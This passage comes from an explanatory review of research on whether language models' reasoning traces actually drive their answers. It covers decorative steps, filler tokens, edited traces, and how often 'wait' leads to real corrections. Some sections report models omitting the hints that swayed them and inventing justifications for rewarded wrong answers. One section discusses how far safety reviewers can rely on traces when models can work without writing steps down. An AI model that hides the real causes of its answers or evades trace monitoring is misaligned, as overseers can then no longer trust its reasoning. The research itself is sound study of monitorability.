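| Stop partway and demand an answer | The missing part mattered, through its content or the extra computation | The model could already answer at that point |
| Delete one step | Nothing else made up for the loss | The step did nothing, or other text supplied the same information |
| Put an error into one step | The model relied on the step | The model ignored the error, or noticed and corrected it |
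| Reword the steps | The wording or style mattered | The meaning was enough, or the model did not need the steps |
| Replace the steps with dots | The content mattered | Extra computation was enough, or the model needed none |

How much an altered step affects the answer depends largely on whether the model must answer at once. If an experimenter changes 161 to 171 in the multiplication but lets the model keep writing, it may correct 23 × 7 back to 161 and still reach 391.

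Demanding an answer at once also misses a step's indirect effects, and a step may matter mainly because of what it leads the model to write next. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model write the rest of the trace many times and compare the outcomes. A model may restate a deleted step a few lines later, so they resample until its content no longer reappears and count the attempts. In their tests on decisions, artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with alternatives the model had written itself. Experiments with artificial edits may therefore understate how much a model's own words matter.

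### Two scores for a whole trace

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues turn the first test in the table into a score. Take a trace of T tokens that ends in the answer y. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to y when it has to answer after k tokens, so that p_T is the probability after the whole trace. The causal importance of the reasoning (CIR) is

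CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 … T

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, y or some other answer, so

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical traces, each cut at five points.

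| Point | Flat trace: probability of y | Divergence from the end | Rising trace: probability of y | Divergence from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0 | | 0.20 |

In the flat trace, the model gave its answer the same probability at the start as at the end, so the text in between made no difference. In the rising trace, the answer became likely only as the model wrote. If the probability had stayed at 0.1 until the last point, the score would have been 0.42, so CIR also depends on how late the answer becomes likely.

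The second score, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns the text rather than the model that wrote it. The researchers delete the answer from the trace t, which leaves t′, and ask a second model (GPT-4o mini) to follow t′ to an answer. The second model does this once with the question q and once without it:

SR = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise

If the two answers agree, the trace contains enough information to indicate an answer without the question. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is lenient, because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step.

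### Outcome rewards and the two scores

Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 kinds of computer-generated puzzle. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Scores that started low rarely improved.

One task gives the model a small grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as mirroring or cropping. The trained model's traces often listed the operations without writing out the resulting grids, even though its accuracy had improved. On a number puzzle called Futoshiki, Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

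The researchers then trained the same model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, it finished about five points higher on average than models that wrote traces. On the remaining tasks, models that wrote traces finished 18 points higher. Low scores therefore seem to identify tasks that the model could learn to do internally. On such tasks the trace makes no difference to success, so by the slope formula for "let me check", the reward does not train the model to improve it.

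But on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. RLVR can therefore make answers depend more on the trace when the problems are hard for the model.

Those steps may still be wrong. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. In the example that Yu and colleagues print, the trained model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Two of these points lie outside the region, but the triangle's area happens to be ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. Neither score is designed to detect such an error, because a model can reach its answer by following unsound steps.

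The experiments used models with at most seven billion weights and traces of up to 1,024 tokens, much shorter than those of leading reasoning models. A later section covers two remedies the researchers found: a little fine-tuning on worked traces before RLVR, and an extra reward for either score.

### Which steps matter?

An average over a whole trace can hide a few steps that affect the answer among many that don't. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore score each sentence separately. They stop the trace after the sentence, add the words "The final result is", and measure the model's confidence in the answer the full trace reaches. They then shift the numbers in the sentence by up to three, or delete the sentence if it has no numbers, and measure again.

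The researchers make this comparison twice. N is the change in confidence when the earlier steps are intact, and S is the change when the numbers in the earlier steps have also shifted. The "true-thinking score" is

TTS = ½(|N| + |S|)

Suppose the sentence is a correct check of an earlier result. With the earlier steps intact, the model's confidence is 97% with the correct check and 96% with an altered one. With the earlier steps altered, its confidence is 60% with the correct check and 20% with the altered one. The score is the average of the two differences, ½(0.01 + 0.40), or about 0.21. The first comparison alone would have made the check look almost useless, even though it can save the answer when the earlier steps are wrong.

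Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. They tested eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion weights. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for the far larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Influence was concentrated in a few steps. When a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 worked on AIME problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

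Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model simplified an expression to cot x, then derived the result again as a check. Altering the check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact.

A low score doesn't prove that the model didn't use a step. Suppose a model works out 23 × 17 as 230 + 161 and then confirms the result as 340 + 51. If either sum is deleted, the other still gives the answer, so a test that removes one at a time gives both low scores, although deleting both might change the answer. A check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model would have revised its answer had the check found one.

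The comparison with altered earlier steps addresses this last point, because a correct check then has an error to correct. But the model must answer immediately, so it can't work out in writing which of two conflicting results is right.

Some checks contained information that the model could have used but didn't. Zhao and colleagues took cases in which a model followed altered earlier steps to a wrong answer despite a correct check. They then shifted the model's internal activity at the words of the check towards the pattern typical of high-scoring steps. At the best layer, this corrected the answer in about 51% of cases.

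Removing many steps at once gives stronger evidence than removing them one by one. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, the model largely kept its accuracy on MATH, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own shortened traces. The smaller model's average trace length on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. But a model may need a failed attempt to find the right approach, even if it no longer needs that attempt once it has written the solution.

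Studies differ on where in the trace the important steps are. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, perhaps partly because some of them state the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a test, run on bracket-matching, logic and school arithmetic, that corrupts one step and removes everything after it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* that this study found that steps lose their influence 70% to 85% of the way through.

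Basu and Chakraborty deleted single sentences from the traces of 16 models, including closed commercial ones. On school word problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 55 points higher with a trace than without one, yet deleting a single step changed its answer less than 4% of the time. A trace can therefore raise a model's score even when no single sentence in it is necessary, because other steps repeat the information or the model can reconstruct it.

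Their claim that reinforcement learning makes individual steps matter is less secure. It rests partly on OpenAI's o4-mini, which changed its answer after 88% of deletions even when it only had to classify a film review as positive or negative. Given just one step, o4-mini repeated its original verdict 1.6% of the time. Random guessing would match that verdict about half the time, so the model probably gave no usable answer in most of these trials. The same fault could have inflated the number of steps that seemed necessary. The two researchers also inferred from the behaviour of Grok-4's reasoning mode in their tests that it was not trained by reinforcement learning. Its developer, xAI, had not disclosed how it was trained.

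### Dots in place of steps

A reasoning trace gives a model both content and extra tokens. The model computes at every token, so even meaningless ones might help. If the extra computation were the only benefit, replacing the words with dots would work just as well.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model can benefit from producing extra tokens before its answer even when those tokens don't spell out any steps. The paper trained a model with 34 million weights to decide whether a list of digit groups contained three groups that added up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. On lists of 12 groups, the model scored 66%, close to chance, when it had to answer immediately, and 100% when it could first produce a row of dots.

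The model learned this only when half of its training examples showed written solutions made of many small, independent sums. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on slightly longer lists, and adding written solutions in which each step built on the last generally didn't help either. Dots can help a model with work it can do in parallel, but they can't replace a long chain in which each step needs the previous result, because dots don't let it write down a result and build on it. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots on ordinary questions.

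Large models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models with dots between each question and its answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to 72%. The filler did not need to be relevant to the question. Counting or reciting the alphabet helped about as much as dots, but scrambled numbers or letters gave results about ten points lower.

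The researchers also showed that the dots affected the answer. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts and copied the model's internal activity at the dots from the first question to the second. The answer to the first question then rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

When DeepSeek V3 solved equations with dots, the intermediate values appeared in its internal activity in much the same order as when it answered immediately, but were spread over the dots. When it wrote out its working instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

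Cutting a trace short removes both its content and the computation its tokens allow, so a high CIR could come partly from the extra computation. A fairer comparison would replace the missing part with filler of the same length, such as dots. But dots have helped only on short tasks, and they are unlikely to explain the value of a trace with hundreds of dependent steps.

### Editing a trace and letting the model continue

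von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, let models keep writing after an edit. They used nine open reasoning models and problems in mathematics, science and logic that every model had already solved. They interrupted each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

- They added a correct step written by another model.
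- They reworded the whole trace up to that point.
- They inserted random characters.
- They inserted an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia.
- They added a wrong step.
- They added a false mathematical fact.
- They inserted the opening of a trace on another topic.

The model then continued eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered almost completely from every kind of edit. In one comparison, where the edit came 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B was robust on 99% of problems and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 65%.

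The models responded to the edited steps in their writing, although their final answers alone would suggest that they had ignored them. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, a distilled 14-billion-weight model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem's actual condition. Recovery also lengthened QwQ-32B's traces, on average by 167% after an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph and by 18% after a false fact.

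Rewording did the most consistent harm, although it kept the meaning. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. After most edits, this share rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences. But rewording removed many of these doubts, and the models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. QwQ-32B's traces became 44% shorter. The wording of a trace, as well as its content, therefore affects what a model does next.

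On the logic problems, adding "Wait" directly after an edit raised the share of robust cases by about 21 points when the edit was an unrelated trace near the beginning. For the other kinds of edit, it added about three points at most.

Since every model had already solved every problem, each could probably reconstruct what an edit had damaged. The results don't show whether models can recover as well on problems at the limit of their ability.

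### When a trace leaves out a cause

The hint experiments change the question instead of the trace. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Brevity does not explain the omissions, because the traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

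The rate depends on the kind of hint and on how the researchers judge the traces. Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that R1 described the influence of the professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. By this measure, reasoning models describe what influenced them more often, but still far from reliably.

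Anthropic also tested whether outcome rewards would make Claude mention hints more often. Training on difficult mathematics and programming problems at first raised the rate by 63% in relative terms on one test and 41% on another. The rate then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. They often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead.

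Barez and colleagues' triangle example showed that a trace can influence the answer and still omit what decided it. A model given a hint for option C may write an argument for C and base its answer on that argument. In other cases, Claude reasoned towards one option and then switched to the hinted one without explanation, so the hint probably affected the answer without going through the argument. Counting how often traces mention the hint does not distinguish between these cases.

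An experimenter could separate the effects of the hint and the trace by removing the hint and keeping the trace. Arditi and colleagues did something similar with their loan model. They switched the applicant's nationality but left the trace unchanged, and most recommendations still followed the trace. Someone could therefore have changed many of the decisions by editing the traces, even though they could not have learned the rule behind those decisions by reading them.

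### What a safety reviewer can infer

Developers and researchers read a model's reasoning traces to catch misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. How much they can conclude from a trace depends partly on whether the model needs it to do the task. They can estimate this by having the model do similar tasks without a trace, and again with filler text in its place.

If accuracy barely falls without the written steps, the task is easy for that model, even if it looks hard to a person. On such tasks, a suspicious statement in the trace is still a reason to investigate, but a trace with nothing suspicious in it offers little reassurance, because the model could have done the relevant work without writing it down. Most of the evidence that written steps are decorative comes from these tasks. Anthropic notes that its own questions were not difficult enough to require a trace.

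If a model's accuracy collapses when it answers without a trace, and filler does not restore it, the model needs to write down at least some of its working. Brauer and colleagues cite an argument by Emmons and colleagues that models struggle to evade monitoring on such tasks without significant help. An innocent trace is then better evidence that the model did not do a long calculation or make a complicated plan for some other end. This does not show that every step matters, or that a reviewer can take the stated reasons at face value.

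Even on a hard task, a trace is weak evidence about influences that can affect the answer without written steps. A hint can make a difficult question easy, because copying the hinted letter takes a single step. This may help explain why Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. To find such influences, a reviewer has to change the suspected cause, as in the loan experiment, and see whether the answer changes.

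Which problems are easy or hard also changes as models improve. DeepSeek V3 can already solve some small systems of equations with nothing but dots before the answer, so a reviewer has to repeat the comparison for each new model. A reviewer with access to a model's internal activity can sometimes recover what the text leaves out. Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, though only on short tasks with clearly defined steps.

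## Do "wait" and "let me check" do any work?

When DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent in its traces. DeepSeek highlighted a trace in which the resulting model, R1-Zero, interrupted itself with "Wait" and went back over its solution, and called this an "aha moment". These observations don't show that reinforcement learning teaches models to reconsider their work, though many researchers have since credited it with doing so. The word may have come from earlier training data, it may not reflect real doubt, and doubt may not lead to a better answer.

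### Where the word comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced "wait" through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models that almost never wrote the word, with no fine-tuning first. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. One of those 17 improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and used the word four times in 2.4 million tokens. "Hmm", "let me check" and other common openers did not take its place.

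By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using "wait" after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, though their base models had not used it. In the open model OLMo-3, the word was almost absent after the first stage of pretraining but appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after the second, whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13. A rise like R1-Zero's therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning introduced the word, unless someone has also counted it in the base model.

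Reinforcement learning can also remove "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never wrote the word in 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The result was nearly the same with a longer token limit, so the shorter answers that training produced do not alone explain why the word disappeared.

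These counts concern a word, and a model can check its work without announcing it.

### Habits that predicted improvement

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for habits instead of words. They trained two base models with three billion weights each, one Qwen and one Llama, using the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. The researchers then used a language model to search the outputs for four habits: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen had shown all four more often than Llama before the training.

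To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first "primed" Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown attempts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display those habits. Llama then improved under reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen if the examples included backtracking. Priming it with empty traces, or with placeholder text of the same length, left it at 30% to 35%, so longer output alone didn't explain the improvement.

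Priming with wrong solutions that showed the habits worked as well as priming with correct ones, which fits the earlier experiments with damaged traces. Rewards can strengthen only habits that a model already shows, and a model can pick up a habit from an example that ends in the wrong answer. It can then learn from the rewards when the habit helps. In line with this, training strengthened backtracking and checking in the primed Llama model but weakened the other two habits, which were less useful on this puzzle.

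Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama with 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text rich in the four habits, and again it caught up with Qwen. Similar text with few of the habits did not help. But they measured the improvement on Countdown, where a player can tell at once that a total is too high, so the result may not hold for problems where a mistake is harder to recognise.

Late in training, Qwen largely stopped describing its checks in comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but it still tried one combination after another until it found the right one. A study that counts phrases would have recorded this change as a decline in checking.

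### Most checks find nothing wrong

Large reasoning models check their answers far more often than they change them. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, collected traces from three models with 32 billion weights on five test sets. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which was stated five to nine times on average. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found that 85% to 95% of rechecks during mathematical work confirmed an earlier result. Kang and colleagues found that once a model had a candidate answer, usually fewer than 2% of its reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

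Models also check their work on easier problems. Long and colleagues found that reflective steps made up a larger share of the reasoning on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME problems. They then built a system that compares each new recheck with a store of past ones and prompts the model to move on if similar rechecks seldom found an error. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

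Checking can be useful even with a low success rate, because when errors are rare, even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms. Kou and colleagues measured how well "wait" signals errors. They gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions that were identical except for one inserted arithmetic error, and recorded whether the word appeared within the next two sentences.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct work |
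|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

If 50 out of 1,000 partial solutions contained an error, then at the trained model's rates "wait" would follow about 37 of those 50 and about 241 of the other 950. Only 13% of the uses of "wait" would follow an error, even though the word is nearly three times as likely after an error as after correct work. Long and colleagues found a similar share of useful rechecks in other models. Training also made the use of "wait" more sensitive to errors in this case, so the word had not become an empty habit.

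### Do changes of course lead to better answers?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested the "aha moment" with a formal definition. They saved copies of a model at regular intervals during training, called checkpoints, and had each one attempt the same problems several times. Checkpoint k has an "aha moment" on a problem if it meets three conditions:

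- Every earlier checkpoint nearly always failed on the problem.
- Earlier checkpoints rarely changed strategy partway through a trace.
- At checkpoint k, P(correct | change of strategy) − P(correct) is greater than a chosen threshold.

Researchers trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles to free a car. They used GPT-4o to label changes of strategy, which appeared in 6.31% of more than a million traces. Only 1.79% of samples met the full definition.

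The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, was right in 2.57% of traces with a change of strategy and 16.44% of traces without one. The results for individual tasks are much less uniform.

| Task | Traces with a change of strategy | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

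Rush Hour supplied about 83% of the traces with a change of strategy, and the model solved almost none of those puzzles. The overall gap therefore mostly reflects how often the model changed strategy on a task it almost always failed. On crosswords, the apparent benefit of changing strategy could not be distinguished from chance when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue.

In mathematics, comparing attempts at the same problem shrank the gap to about eight points but did not eliminate it. The remaining gap does not show that changing strategy did harm. A model probably changes strategy more often in attempts that are already going badly, just as people who take medicine are on average sicker than people who don't. The training also raised the model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, so the study is weaker evidence about models that reinforcement learning has greatly improved.

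Backtracking can also accompany higher accuracy. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that work through a question in internal steps without writing any words. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model favored one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it. A model can evidently backtrack, then, without writing a phrase such as "wait". Accuracy was 34% higher on the questions where it switched than on the rest. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question, which suggests that the model had moved past a superficial match.

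### Does the phrase reflect a real doubt?

Boppana and colleagues used their probes to compare a model's written doubts with its internal state. In 215 of 522 traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote on MMLU questions, the probe was at least 90% confident of the model's final answer throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others, so written doubt was more than twice as common where the probe found signs of internal doubt. Boppana and colleagues claim in their abstract that such turns occur "almost exclusively" where the model's belief shifts substantially, but a rate of 2.0% in the most confident traces is too high for that.

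On an MMLU question about a print statement in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. The model then described a difference between the two versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Such close timing was not typical. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider soon after a shift in the probe's prediction, but not on GPQA. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also varied with how large a shift the researchers counted and how many steps they allowed between the two events.

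Because these probes track only the final answer, they can miss a doubt about an intermediate step. Cheng and colleagues instead asked a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 whenever it had just proposed an answer. They averaged the model's internal activity separately for high and low ratings, and took the difference between the two averages as a "confidence direction".

Adding this direction to the model's activity right after a proposed answer made words like "wait" or "but" 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to come next, depending on the model. Subtracting it made them 36 to 42 points more likely. A signal closely tied to the model's stated confidence can therefore control whether it backtracks, though the experiment does not show that the model normally relies on this signal as much. In some traces, the model also gave up and settled on an answer in which it expressed little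 confidence.

### What happens without the doubt?

If backtracking improves answers, suppressing it should make a model less accurate. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, tested this. It found that the decision to change course forms before the model writes a word such as "wait". Removing the internal signal behind that decision cut the rate of backtracking roughly in half but did not change accuracy, in several model families and on both mathematical and other problems. The paper concludes that backtracking is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning.

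*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* also supports the claim about timing. It reports that a probe can predict that a model will backtrack in its next step better than features of the text can. "Wait" is then more like a sign of a decision than its cause, although it can influence what comes next once the model has written it.

The conclusion about accuracy is less certain. About half of the backtracking remained. If the removed half was mostly checks on correct work, removing it would not lower accuracy, even if the remaining checks caught real errors. Suppressing backtracking after training also does not show whether the model needed it to learn, as Llama did on Countdown, because the trained model may no longer need it.

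Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of making a model more confident depends on when it is done. When they added the confidence direction continuously after a model had proposed an answer, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and repeated their answers about four fewer times, with little loss of accuracy. When they added a weak version from the first token, Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they started after 5,000 tokens instead, its accuracy was 79.2%. They suspect that early overconfidence makes a model skip revisions at steps that the rest of the solution depends on. However, the five-point fall amounts to only six of 120 attempts, and the other two models lost less accuracy.

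*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that prevents a model from writing "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and other words common in its traces, and reports shorter traces with acceptable accuracy. But a model may express the same doubt in other words. Kou and colleagues mention one fine-tuned model that seldom writes "wait" but very often starts sentences with "but" or "perhaps".

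A model may also correct itself without comment. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted an error into a trace and let the model continue. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, openly corrected it in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in the remaining 45.3%.

### Borrowing a trained model's choices

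All of these experiments start from a model that already has its reasoning habits. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead gave a base model selected pieces of a trained model's behaviour. They produced the trained model by applying GRPO to Qwen3-4B-Base without fine-tuning it first. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, average accuracy rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and habitually began with "Alright, I have this problem".

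In the main experiment, both models received the same text at every step, and the program compared their most likely next tokens. If the two tokens matched, the program sampled the next token from the base model's probabilities, as usual. If they differed, it used the trained model's token. This happened at only about 4% of positions, and the base model generated the rest.

| What the base model did | Accuracy |
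|---|---|
| Wrote without help | 10.00% |
| Began with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Began with "Alright, I" | 11.61% |
| Began with "Alright", then used its own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% |
| Used the trained model's top choice wherever the models disagreed | 18.44% |
| Had to write "Wait" in place of a new section header after a formula | 4.48% |
| Had to write "Wait" whenever it was among the five likeliest next tokens | 6.25% |
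| *Trained model, for comparison* | 19.32% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement because the base model continued from each borrowed token. Its responses nearly doubled in length, almost matching the trained model's.

The word "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement, perhaps because it leads the base model into a more careful style of solution that it had already learned. This figure is imprecise, since adding "I" to the opening reduced it to 17% and the base model's accuracy varied by about two points between runs. The later choices mattered more. Every response in the main experiment also began with "Alright", and the tokens borrowed from the trained model after that word added another 5.2 points. Making the base model use its own most probable token at the same places added only 1.5 points, so most of this benefit came from which token the trained model chose.

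Few of the tokens borrowed from the trained model expressed doubt. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Ordinary words and rephrasings made up 74.7% of the borrowed tokens that changed the text, while opening and pause words, including "Alright" and "Wait", made up only 2.1%. Some of the ordinary changes corrected the content. For example, in a game where players may remove one or four pieces, the base model was about to write that a player tries to remove two, but the trained model chose "four".

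Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its accuracy by more than half, which gives no sign that a few well-placed pauses account for much of the benefit. Under the rule based on the five likeliest tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model writes the word about that often. Those responses may already have been going wrong, since the rule inserts the word more often when the model is inclined to hesitate. But that cannot explain why the header rule lowered accuracy across the whole set of problems. Combining forced "Waits" with the "Alright" opening reduced accuracy to 0.26%.

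### When a check pays off

The fixed rules interrupted the model whether or not anything was wrong. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Let e be the probability that the current result is wrong, f the probability that a check repairs a wrong result, and h the probability that it spoils a right one. The check then changes the chance of being right by

e·f − (1 − e)·h

This is the difference S₁ − S₀ from the slope formula, taken at one point in a trace. Suppose a check repairs half of all errors and spoils 2% of correct results. Where the model is wrong half the time, checking raises accuracy by 24 percentage points. Where it is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises accuracy by 0.6 points, and where it is wrong 1% of the time, checking lowers it by 1.5 points. Averaged over a whole trace, the effect could be close to zero even if a few checks helped a lot.

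Figures from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro allow a rough test of whether "wait" helps. They had their smallest model answer each mathematics problem, then asked it again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The second try corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong. Because most of the first answers were wrong, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. At the same rates, a model that was right more than about half the time would have lost accuracy. The added sentence may not account for all of the gain, since a second try without it would also have changed many answers. The chemistry student, by contrast, lost accuracy when told that it was wrong.

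Reinforcement learning could therefore improve a model by teaching it where to stop and check, even if it could already do the checking. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a well-placed check. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two cases, and the response counted 51 pairs in one and 67 in the other, 118 in total. The base model was about to start a new section, but the trained model's choice was "Wait". The response then went on to check whether the cases overlapped. Both included (0, 0), so the total was corrected to 117. The base model wrote most of this check, yet it had never reached 117 in 16 attempts on its own.

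A well-placed doubt does not help if the model does not act on it. In a problem about a rhombus centred at the origin, another response assumed that the diagonals lay along the coordinate axes. The trained model's "Wait" came directly afterwards, followed by the right question, whether they had to lie there. The response then kept the assumption and answered 959 instead of 480, so in the formula e was high but f was low.

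Two examples cannot show how much of the improvement came from expressing doubt at the right points. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that could measure this. It would take only the reflective words from the trained model, at the positions where that model produces them, and compare the results with those of a rule that inserts the same words equally often.

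## Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring out what was there?

When Zhang and colleagues' base model took 4% of its tokens from a trained model, it recovered most of that model's advantage, so it must already have been able to write much of the rest. Many researchers conclude from results like this that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, making it more likely to give solutions it could already produce some of the time. This does not imply that what the training teaches is superficial, though some readers infer that it does. A rare ability can be sound, and a model that uses it reliably can do things in practice that it could not do before.

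### Rare methods, good and bad

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) built a clear case of sound sharpening in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained small models from scratch to multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples gave the running product after each number, and the rest gave only the answer. This problem is extremely hard to learn from answers alone, so the models learned the step-by-step method and guessed whenever they skipped the steps.

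The models also copied the proportions in their training data. They used the steps in a quarter of their attempts and were always right when they did. In the other three quarters, they guessed and were right half the time, so their overall accuracy was 62.5%. When they had to pick the most probable token each time, they always guessed. The researchers then applied GRPO with a reward for only the final number, and accuracy rose to 100% within a few rounds.

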